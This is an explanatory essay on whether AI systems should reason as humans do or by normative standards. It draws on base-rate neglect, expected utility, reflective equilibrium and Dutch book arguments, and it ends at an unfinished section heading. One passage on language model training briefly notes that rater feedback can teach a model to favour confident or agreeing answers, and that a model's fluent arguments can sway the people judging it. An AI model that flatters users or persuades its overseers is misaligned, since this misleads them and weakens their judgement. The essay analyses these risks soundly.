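# Whether AI systems should reason as humans do: descriptive and normative standards for machine reasoning

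## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) need some idea of what good reasoning is, if only to judge a system's answers. Human reasoning is the obvious model, but psychologists have found, in experiments going back to the 1960s, that people depart from the rules of logic, probability and consistent choice in regular ways. The best-known work began in the early 1970s with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and philosophers and psychologists have argued ever since about what it means for human rationality. The same findings raise the question of whether an AI system should reason as people do, as the rules require, or by some other standard.

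A problem about a medical test shows how far human reasoning can depart from the rules of probability. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test catches every case, but it also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive, and the doctor knows nothing else about them. How likely is this person to have the disease?

If 100,000 people take the test, about 100 of them have the disease, and all 100 test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. That makes 5,095 positive results, only 100 of them from people with the disease, so the chance that someone who tests positive has it is about 2%.

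Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum. It gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in. Write D for having the disease and + for a positive result, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / [P(+ | D) × P(D) + P(+ | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability of disease before the test. Here it is the base rate, which is how common the disease is in the population. The rule gives (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), which is 0.001 / 0.05095, or 0.0196. The positive result is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of disease by 20, from 1:999 to 20:999. The odds are still low because they were so low before the test.

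In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published the answers that 60 people at Harvard Medical School gave to this question. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe the sample as 20 fourth-year students, 20 house officers (doctors still in training) and 20 attending physicians. Only 11 people (18%) answered 2%, while 45% gave the most common answer, 95%. The average answer was 56%.

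People who answer 95% probably subtract 5% from 100%, reasoning that a test that is wrong about 5% of healthy people must be right 95% of the time. But 95% is the share of healthy people who test negative, and it doesn't account for how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. The answer of 95% would be correct only if about half of the people tested had the disease.

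The original question did not say that the test catches every case. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) point out that 2% is correct only if the test misses nobody, the population base rate is the right prior, and the person was drawn at random from the population. Missed cases hardly matter, because the answer would still be 1.6% if the test caught only 80% of cases. The prior matters a great deal. A doctor who supposes that people usually get tested because something seems wrong might start from 1 in 10 and arrive at 69%, which is still well short of 95%. Respondents were told to assume they knew nothing about symptoms or signs, which was meant to rule this out, but it's hard to know how literally each of them took it.

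The result has held up. Science News (2014), in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, reported that Arjun Manrai and collaborators repeated the question at Harvard in the same words. Of 61 students, physicians and other hospital staff, 14 got it right, and 95% was again the most common answer. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, though on half of the problems an answer had to match the calculated value almost exactly to count as correct. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, but groups this small could hide a modest difference.

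A medical AI should presumably answer 2%, and few people who have followed the arithmetic would want a different answer. The disagreement is about why it should give that answer. The people Casscells and his colleagues asked were experts or close to it, and an AI built to match their answers would say 95% nearly half the time. If 2% is correct, something other than the experts' first answers must make it correct, and explaining what takes some work.

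### Describing, judging and advising

In *From Is to Ought*, Elqayam and Over (2016) divide the study of human thinking into the questions of what it is like and what it ought to be like. A descriptive claim is about how people or machines reason, such as "Forty-five percent of the Harvard group said 95%". A normative claim is about how they ought to reason or act, such as "the answer to give is 2%". David Hume denied that normative claims follow from descriptive ones, and much of the dispute over machine reasoning depends on whether that denial applies here.

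"The doctors got it wrong" is partly a descriptive claim and partly a normative one. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) use the term "evaluative" for work that measures how well actual reasoning meets a standard, and they note that the standard is often tacit. Anyone who disputes the verdict can therefore question either the account of what the doctors did or the standard used to judge it.

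A prescriptive claim is advice for improving the reasoning of actual people. One example is teaching doctors to turn percentages into counts of people, as in the 100,000 above, since people tend to answer better with counts. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, give another example. A man cannot decide between two very different options, A and C. His adviser invents an option B, and the man comfortably prefers A to B and B to C. Most normative theories require preferences to be transitive, so he should prefer A to C, and the adviser uses this requirement to help him decide. But real people's preferences sometimes run in a circle, and a different intermediate option might have led the man to C. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky recognize this risk and treat prescription as a craft that draws on normative theory and psychology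 but is not reducible to either.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues from the purpose of the field that normative standards should be kept separate from descriptions of how people reason. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) holds that researchers must justify their standards independently of what people are observed to do. If they assumed that people are rational and took the standard from people's behaviour, they would conclude that people are rational and that nothing needs fixing. That seems right about behaviour as observed, but it is less clear that the argument rules out a standard drawn from people's considered judgement, after they have seen the arithmetic and changed their minds.

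Baron also separates the normative from the prescriptive, for a more practical reason. Working out the ideal choice in full takes time, and a person may lose more from the delay than they gain from the better choice. Good advice may therefore be to use a rule of thumb, even when the standard for judging the result stays the same.

### The standard picture

Most of these researchers assume what the philosopher Edward Stein called the standard picture, the view that good reasoning obeys logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Samuels and Stich (2004) explain in *Rationality and Psychology* that its principles come from these formal theories. For instance, in probability theory, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. The corresponding principle is that reasoners shouldn't be more confident that tomorrow will be wet and windy than that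 it will be wet. A principle about evidence comes from Bayes' rule in the same way.

In this literature, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements from a stated standard, so random errors do not count. The definition leaves open whether the standard is the right one. Someone can agree that base-rate neglect is a bias relative to Bayes' rule and still ask why judgements should follow that rule.

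Logic and probability govern belief. For choice, the standard picture relies on expected utility theory, which tells a reasoner how to choose without knowing what will come of each act. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is, or how strongly the chooser prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability if the act is done:

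EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the outcomes", and according to the theory, one should pick the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the walker should leave it. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough to apply the formula, which also requires how much better one outcome is than another.

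This matters for the patient with the positive test, because a 2% chance of disease does not settle what to do next. The decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, which probability theory does not determine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follow-up scan harms any patient by 1 unit through worry and discomfort, and that early treatment benefits a patient who is ill by 100 units. The scan's expected value is then 0.0196 × 100 − 1 = 0.96, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it is worth having even though the patient is almost certainly healthy. If early treatment were worth only 30 units, the scan's expected value would be about −0.41 and the patient should skip it.

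Economists have also often used expected utility theory descriptively, to predict what people will choose. Many of its predictions are bad but, as the encyclopedia notes, that doesn't settle whether people should follow the theory.

### Utilitarianism and two meanings of "frame"

The patient's scan affects mainly the patient, but many decisions affect a large number of people. Utilitarianism, a moral theory with a similar structure, says that the right act in such cases is the one that produces the greatest sum of welfare. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly take it to measure a person's preferences, which makes it harder to add up across people. If Alice's utilities are based only on her preferences and Bob's only on his, 10 for Alice may not be as much as 10 for Bob. Utilitarians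 therefore need a common scale, which someone choosing only for themselves can do without.

A utilitarian also needs to know whom to include. The sum can be written as

W(A) = Σ w(i) × welfare of i if A is done

where i runs over the beings that count and w(i) is the weight each one gets. The scope of the calculation is this set of beings together with their weights. Suppose a dam would bring 2 units of welfare to each of 100 townspeople and cost each of 50 villagers downstream 5 units. Counting only the town, the dam scores +200. Counting everyone equally, it scores −50.

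People sometimes call the choice of scope the "frame" of a moral question, but psychologists use the word for something different, the way a choice is worded. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in different but equivalent words. Bell and his co-authors report an experiment in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. For treatment B, the figures are 100, 79 and 26. When the outcomes were given as numbers of survivors, 37% of participants preferred B, compared with 61% when they were given as numbers of deaths.

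A utilitarian who reaches a new verdict about the dam after counting the villagers is consistent, because the change of scope alters what goes into the sum. Rewording the problem doesn't change any outcome or probability, so by the expected utility formula the choice should not change either, unless the wording itself affects someone's welfare or carries information.

### Human and rational aims for AI

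AI researchers have disagreed from the start about whether to copy people or to aim at an ideal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, sort the field's aims by two distinctions, human against rational and thought against behaviour, which gives four combinations:

- **Thinking humanly** means reproducing the mental steps people take. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the order and timing of the steps in their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, with those of people solving the same problems.
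- **Acting humanly** means behaving like a person, whatever goes on inside. Alan Turing's test of 1950 is the usual example: a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its written replies from a human being's.
- **Thinking rationally** means drawing correct inferences, in the tradition that runs from Aristotle's syllogisms to modern logic and probability theory.
- **Acting rationally** means doing whatever has the best expected outcome, with or without inference. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex, and usually a better response than careful thought.

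Russell and Norvig report that building machines that act rationally has been AI's main aim for most of its history. They compare AI with aviation, which succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds. They also caution that perfect rationality takes more computation than any machine has, and that a rational machine still needs someone to give it the right objective.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't fit neatly under any one of these aims. They are first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. The text is cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. If people writing about test results tend to write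 95%, a model that predicts them well will tend to write it too. But the same model has also trained on statistics textbooks that do the sum correctly, and the wording of a question may affect which answer it gives. In a later stage, people write sample answers or pick the better of two, and further training makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. This can correct mistakes, but it can also pass on the raters' own weaknesses, such as a liking for answers that sound confident or agree with them. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result, so a wrong answer earns no reward however persuasive it looks. The finished model therefore combines habits learned from human writing and ratings with others learned from being held to a correct answer.

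There are four main positions on which standard such a system should meet, and all of them can accept 2% as the medical AI's answer. The first is that the standard comes from human judgement, so 2% is right because people who think the problem through come to accept both the answer and the rule behind it. The second is that the standard is independent of human practice, so 2% would be right even if every doctor kept saying 95%. The third is that the standard depends on the reasoner's limits and surroundings, and requires the best use of the time, information and computing power available. A machine that can do the calculation with very little time or computing power should therefore do it, regardless of what a tired doctor with a full waiting room should do. The fourth is that the standard depends on the machine's job, so 2% is right for a system that advises patients, but a system built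 to simulate doctors for a psychology experiment should say 95% about as often as they do.

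## The view that the standard comes from human judgement

Suppose one of the Harvard doctors asks why the answer should be 2%. A statistician can derive it from Bayes' rule, and Bayes' rule from the axioms of probability. The statistician can also give arguments for the axioms, but the doctor still has to judge whether those arguments are any good. Checking the rule against medical records also requires judgement, because someone must decide whether past patients are a guide to future ones. Every defence of a standard seems to end with somebody finding a premise or a step convincing, and some philosophers conclude that there is no higher authority than human judgement.

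On this view, the doctors' first answers can still be wrong, because its defenders distinguish what someone says at first from what they accept after thinking it over. Most of them start from an idea of the American philosopher Nelson Goodman.

### Goodman's account of justification

Goodman was working on Hume's puzzle about what justifies the belief that bread won't poison people tomorrow. Bread has nourished people so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow will be different. According to *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980), Goodman first asked what a justification would be. It can't be a guarantee, because good arguments about the future sometimes have false conclusions. He turned to deductive logic, where people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the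 inferences they accept. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up.

Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was harmless: "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either." He said the same about reasoning from past to future. The belief about bread is justified because it follows from rules that match the predictions people make and stand by. The political philosopher John Rawls later applied this method to moral principles and called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

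The medical test shows how the adjustment can work. Suppose a doctor who got 95% by subtracting 5% from 100% applies the same rule to smallpox, which no longer infects anyone. A smallpox test with the same error rate would come out positive for 5% of people, and by the doctor's rule each of them would be 95% likely to have smallpox. No doctor would accept that, so the rule has to change. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for smallpox because it includes the base rate. Once the doctor accepts Bayes' rule, they also have to give up their answer of 95% for the original disease, which is rare but does exist. The doctor has then changed both a rule and a judgement, using only things they already believed or came to see for themselves.

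Goodman gave no advice about whether to change the rule or reject the inference when the two conflict. Stich and Nisbett suspect he thought many ways of settling the conflict would be equally acceptable. If so, two careful people could start from the same conflict and end up with different rules.

### Cohen's argument that people can't be shown to be irrational

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a much bolder conclusion in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had spent a decade reporting systematic errors in reasoning, and Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary adults to be irrational underneath. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

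1. A theory of how people ought to reason needs evidence, and the evidence consists of intuitions about particular cases. An intuition is an immediate, untaught inclination to judge something, such as that a conclusion follows.
2. The theorist looks for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions. A few exceptions don't matter, just as small departures from the ideal gas laws don't matter to a physicist.
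3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen calls their competence, uses the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way.
4. The two theories therefore contain the same principles. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and the theory of how they ought to reason would change to match.
5. So the competence of normal adults can't be irrational. Experiments can only reveal errors of performance, which are failures to apply the competence because of inattention, poor memory and the like.

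Cohen took the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. As Samuels and colleagues explain, Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have an internal grammar, a set of rules they use unconsciously. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still has the grammar. On Cohen's view, a doctor who answers 95% has made a similar slip. That is believable in this case, since most doctors would probably accept every step of the count of 100,000 patients.

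Cohen thought that norms of reasoning are no more about intuitions than physics is about meter readings. This makes the position more modest, because human judgement could be the only evidence for the standard without being what makes it correct. But it also makes the fourth step harder to defend. Meters can be systematically wrong, and physicists discover this with other instruments. If intuitions are only evidence, they might be systematically wrong too. Cohen needs the further claim that only other intuitions could correct them, and even then a person's intuitions about one kind of case might overturn their intuitions about another.

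Stich's own objection is that the argument assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, so he sees no reason to assume that everyone reasons by the same principles. The only answer he finds in Cohen is a brief suggestion that the competence may be innate. If people's competences differ, the argument produces several theories of how to reason and no way to choose between them. This isn't a problem for linguists, because nobody needs to know whether French or Korean is the correct language, but a patient does need to know whether the answer is 2% or 95%. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone. Stich rejects both because either could make a plainly bad way of reasoning correct. His later paper *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive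 Diversity* is about how to choose between ways of thinking.

How serious this problem is depends on how much people differ in their reasoning competence. Different answers to a test question don't prove different competences, because some people may have made a slip. In 1985 Stich thought large differences in competence were very plausible, but his evidence was mostly about people's answers.

### Bad rules that people accept

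Stich and Nisbett object to Goodman's account on the grounds that many people already have bad rules in reflective equilibrium. The objection doesn't depend on deep differences between people. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to come up. Plenty of gamblers bet this way, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think they would reject the rule if someone stated it to them. At least one professional, Henry Coppée, endorsed it in print. He wrote in an 1874 edition of *Elements of Logic* that if a face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger." For Coppée the rule and the bets agreed, so by Goodman's account both were justified.

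Another example comes from experiments on judging whether a treatment works. Participants saw figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

In each group 87.5% recovered, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment has any effect. Many participants still concluded that it worked. They explained that most of the treated patients got better, so the rule they stated matched the inference they made.

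Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their evidence is anecdote and conjecture. The experiments are stronger evidence that people use bad rules than that they stand by those rules after serious thought, which is what Goodman's account is about. Still, Coppée is probably not the only person who has accepted the gambler's fallacy after thinking about it.

A follower of Goodman could accept the result and say that the rule was justified for Coppée, though not for us. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre and say that almost everyone agrees. But their objection relies on their own considered judgement that the gambler's fallacy is a bad rule. They seem to have shown that one person's equilibrium is not enough to justify a rule, which is weaker than showing that something other than human judgement must set the standard.

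### Experts and background theory

One repair is to count a rule as justified if the experts accept it on reflection. Coppée's dice rule then fails, because today's experts on probability reject it. Stich and Nisbett consider this account a big improvement on Goodman's. It also fits how sensible people behave, since those who find a statistical principle counterintuitive usually start to distrust their intuition when they learn that statisticians accept the principle.

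It is hard to say who the experts are. The doctors at Harvard were experts on disease, and nearly half of them wrongly said 95%. Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his logic book first appeared, so he was presumably someone a student would have consulted. If experts are the people society treats as experts, they can be wrong, and if they are the people who reason well, we need to know what good reasoning is before we can find them.

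Stich and Nisbett reject the simple version for a related reason. Someone who says "the authorities reject this rule, but it is justified" may be foolish, but isn't contradicting themselves, as they would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the authorities". Stich and Nisbett therefore propose that calling a rule justified means saying that it matches the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. On this account, some arguments about reasoning are about whom we should listen to, and they may have no rational solution. In his 1985 paper, Stich is more positive about experts, and compares psychologists who grade the public's reasoning with physicists who grade the public's physics.

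The other repair keeps the individual as judge but requires wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must fit both their judgements about cases and their background theories, meaning their other beliefs about how the world works. Stich and Nisbett describe this repair without using that name, and they report that it often works. They ask someone who believes the gambler's fallacy whether past throws of a die have any causal effect on later ones. When the person says no, they ask how a long run without a six could make a six more likely, and the person usually becomes willing to give up the rule.

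But Stich and Nisbett could also argue for the gambler's fallacy. They told a few people who rejected it that a fair coin gives about equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads to even things out. Some began to wonder, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there because they didn't want to convert anyone. They concluded that people who reflect with suitable "guidance" could end up accepting many different rules, good and bad.

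The argument about the coin contains a mistake that its audience can find, which gives defenders of this view a reply. Suppose a coin comes up heads ten times and someone then tosses it 1,000 more times. On average, those tosses give 500 heads, bringing the total to 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5%. With 100,000 more tosses instead, the average share is 50.005%. The proportion gets closer to half without any extra tails because the first ten heads make up less and less of the total. Someone who hears both arguments has good reason to reject the fallacy again. So the fair test of a rule is whether people still accept it after hearing the case on both sides, not just one persuasive argument. I don't expect every dispute to end this neatly, though. And a defender who says that only *sound* arguments count as proper reflection needs a standard of soundness that doesn't come from that reflection.

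### Asking people again after they have seen the analysis

Researchers can find out what some people accept after reflection by asking them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. On this view, economists should not call a choice a mistake if the person understands the analysis and is still happy with the choice.

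The standard test case is a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais put to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, in 1952. In Savage's version, a lottery has 100 tickets and the prizes depend on which one is drawn:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
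| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so it seems they shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore rules out this combination of preferences, as does expected utility theory. Allais thought the combination was reasonable because A offers a certain fortune and neither C nor D does.

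Savage himself at first chose the combination his own theory forbids. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, recounts how he then convinced himself that he had made an error. Gilboa's test is supposed to work this way, but Savage had an obvious interest in the outcome.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 participants a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Each participant made their choices, read an argument against them, and then chose again. Breaking Savage's principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small, but a much later repeat with 147 people and real payments produced a similar result. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading the argument for it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading the argument against it. The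 total who obeyed it therefore barely changed, from 87 to 86. Both arguments persuaded some people, much as Stich and Nisbett would have predicted.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result that looks much better for Savage. They studied six axioms, or basic rules of consistent choice. One was transitivity, which they explained to participants with coloured circles. Participants could let a rule determine a relevant choice or make the choice themselves. For example, someone who picked A over B and B over C could use transitivity to get A over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered "control axioms" that reversed the conclusion, so that the same person would get C over A. This was to check that people weren't just agreeing to any rule an experimenter showed them.

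Participants chose the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10%. In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants chose all six real axioms and 64.5% chose no control axiom. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had chosen an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw the axiom they had chosen next to the lottery choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or change nothing. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13% and changed nothing in just over a third.

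Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but are careful not to say that all violations are mistakes. I think the remaining third is at least as interesting. These people wanted the rule, saw that their choices broke it, and kept both the rule and the choices. Goodman's method requires revising one or the other, and they revised neither, at least during the experiment.

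The results also differ greatly between axioms, which the average doesn't show. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and asked, for each axiom, whether people revised their choices more often to fit it than to fit its control version. They found good evidence of this only for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks one option from three still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives. They found no such effect for the independence axiom, the lottery version of Savage's principle, which agrees with Slovic and Tversky. Few participants in the original laboratory study chose control axioms, so its comparisons for single axioms provide only limited evidence.

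Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice when they break the more complicated axioms. That could explain why they found no effect for independence, but it doesn't obviously explain why they also found none for "consistency", the very simple rule that someone who picks one lottery over another should pick it every time. The method may also explain the results. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since Gilboa's proposal, and separates those in which people are taught a rule in the abstract from those in which experimenters argue with them about choices they have made. People may find a rule more appealing before they have seen what following it would make them give up.

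### Whether understanding can pick out the right rule

Gilboa's test awkwardly counts people as rational when they keep a choice because they didn't follow the explanation. This could happen often. In experiments that Stich describes, people had to say which hidden parts of some cards they needed to see to check a rule. When the experimenter uncovered a card that broke the rule, many agreed that it did but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see the hidden part.

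Under Slovic and Tversky's understanding/acceptance principle, the better people understand a sound rule of reasoning, the more likely they should be to accept it. In 1999 the psychologist Keith Stanovich used the principle in reverse to find out which rule is sound. If people move towards an answer as their understanding improves, he took that as a clue that the answer is right. He also treated the answers of people with more cognitive ability as a clue.

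Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, object to this view using Peter Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. By classical logic the answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with something other than a 3 can break the rule. Only 10 to 20% of participants give this answer, but they tend to be the most able, and Stanovich and his colleague Richard West took this as support for logic as the standard. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater found that the majority's choices made sense as a way of gaining information, and concluded that information theory was the standard. Elqayam and Evans argue that neither the most able participants' choices nor the majority's can show how people ought to reason, as part of their wider objection to deriving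 norms from facts. Stanovich had acknowledged the problem himself, and he and West later gave up this way of choosing between standards.

Buckwalter and Stich (2011), in *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories*, agree with Elqayam and Evans that psychologists should stick to describing reasoning, but think the objection to inferring norms from facts is too quick. Many philosophers accept the inference from "these rules are in reflective equilibrium" to "these rules are justified", and regard it as the best way to justify a rule. Anyone who rejects every inference from facts to norms has to explain what is wrong with this one.

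Buckwalter and Stich's own explanation is the old worry about people who reason differently, now supported by newer psychology. They concede that the worry had little influence before, because there was no evidence that people's competences could differ much. But many psychologists now think that people reason with two systems, and Buckwalter and Stich argue that each would have its own competence. If people learn much of the second system from teachers and their culture, its rules will vary from person to person, and it is hard to believe that everyone's rules are faultless.

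I think the appeal to reflective equilibrium is a better defence of Goodman's view than of Stanovich's. The finding that able students choose A and 7 only describes their test answers, because nobody asked them to compare the rule with their other judgements and revise whichever seemed worse. If they had done so and agreed, their agreement would be a better reason to accept the rule, though someone would still have to defend the premise that such agreement justifies anything.

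### What a machine should copy

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that AI's standard of rationality rests on a description of how humans reason. On the view considered here, that description must be of the reasoning people would accept after reflection, rather than how they actually reason. The developers of a medical AI could ask the doctors for their answers, show them the count of 100,000 patients and the smallpox case, let a colleague argue for 95%, and ask again. They should train the AI on the second answers, which would probably be close to 2%, rather than the first.

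The same procedure gives no single answer about Allais's gambles, because some people still want the certain fortune after hearing both arguments and others don't. A machine that chooses for one person can follow that person's considered preference, but one that chooses for many needs a further rule about whose reflection counts. Stich and Nisbett thought that question might have no rational solution.

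Developers would also have to be careful about who presents the arguments. Two professors could make students doubt a correct belief about coins, and a language model can produce fluent arguments for either side of almost any question. If the model explains the problem to the people who are supposed to judge it, their agreement may show only that the model is persuasive. Showing them the best case for each answer, from different sources, would help.

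A machine's reasoning can also be too long for anyone to follow. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because people can accept the rules that a proof-checking program applies without reading every line of the proof. There is usually no such program for a forecast or a medical judgement, so people can endorse the machine's general method or its record, but not the reasoning itself.

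## The view that the standard is independent of human practice

Some philosophers think that the standard for good reasoning doesn't depend on what anyone finds convincing. They think it is like the standard for forecasts, which people can check by comparing probabilities recorded in advance with what happened, without following the forecaster's reasoning. On their view, 2% is the right answer to the medical question even if everyone gets it wrong, just as a hill's height stays the same even if every surveyor makes the same mistake in measuring it.

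Deductive logic fits this view best. If the premises of a valid argument are true, the conclusion must be true, whether or not anyone sees why it follows. Probability is harder to defend this way, because a dry day doesn't prove that someone was wrong to be 60% confident of rain. Two well-known arguments are nevertheless meant to show that any reasoner's confidence must obey the axioms of probability.

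### The Dutch book argument

Suppose an agent, whether a person or a machine, is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. This violates the axioms, because the two figures must add up to 100%. A bookmaker offers one ticket that pays 100 if it rains and another that pays 100 if it doesn't. The agent values each ticket at 60, so it buys both for 120. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 whatever the weather.

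A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the idea only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti. The theorem behind the argument covers every way of breaking the axioms. If the agent is only 40% confident each way, for example, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for a total of 80 and collects 100. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to an agent whose prices obey the axioms. The argument needs both results, since obeying the axioms would have little point if the agent could still face a certain loss.

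The agent could decline to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that breaking the axioms can also guarantee a profit. If someone buys both tickets from the agent at 60 each, the agent takes in 120 and pays out only 100. Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and answers it by assuming that agents accept bets that look fair or better than fair. An agent who is 50% confident each way will then also sell both tickets at 60, since each seems worth only 50, and make the same profit. But this agent won't buy at 60, and so avoids the loss.

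This still doesn't cover an agent who never bets. Ramsey and de Finetti thought the real fault was a kind of inconsistency, which the bets only reveal. Together the two tickets are worth exactly 100, because one of them must pay. The agent's separate values for them add up to 120, so it has two prices for the same thing, even if it refuses to trade. This reply is better, but a critic can object that adding the separate prices already assumes something close to the rule in dispute.

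A similar argument supports transitivity, which is one part of expected utility theory. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap. After three swaps they hold what they started with and have less money. The rest of the theory is harder to defend this way. Over many small, separate gambles, always taking the one with the highest expected winnings will almost certainly earn the most money. But Allais's gambles come once and can change a person's life, so the long-run argument gives little reason to give up the certain fortune.

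### The accuracy argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce defended the axioms without mentioning money. His argument is about how close an agent's credences, or degrees of confidence, are to the truth. One common measure is the Brier score. It gives a statement the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, squares the gap between that value and the credence, and adds up the results:

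Brier score = Σ (credence − truth value)²

A lower score is better. If it rains, the agent with 60% confidence in rain and 60% in no rain scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the score is also 0.52. An agent with 50% confidence in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The first agent is therefore further from the truth than it needs to be, and it can work this out without any evidence about the weather.

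An agent who leans towards rain can improve in the same way. Credences of 70% in rain and 50% in no rain score 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Taking ten points off each gives 60% and 40%, which score 0.32 and 0.72. Whenever the two credences don't add up to 100%, changing both by the same amount so that they do lowers the score by half the square of the gap between their original sum and 100%, which here is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. If they already add up to 100%, no other pair scores better both if it rains and if it doesn't.

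The argument depends on squaring the errors. Without the squares, the first agent's errors add up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and the second agent's to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so neither does better. Defenders reply that unsquared errors are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would expect the smallest unsquared error from announcing 100%. With squared errors, the best announcement is 60%. Statisticians call a score proper if people expect to do best by announcing what they actually believe. Anyone who wants honest forecasts has a good reason to use a proper score, but it's less obvious that this is also a reason to use one to measure how far a belief is from the truth.

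### Why truth should be the goal

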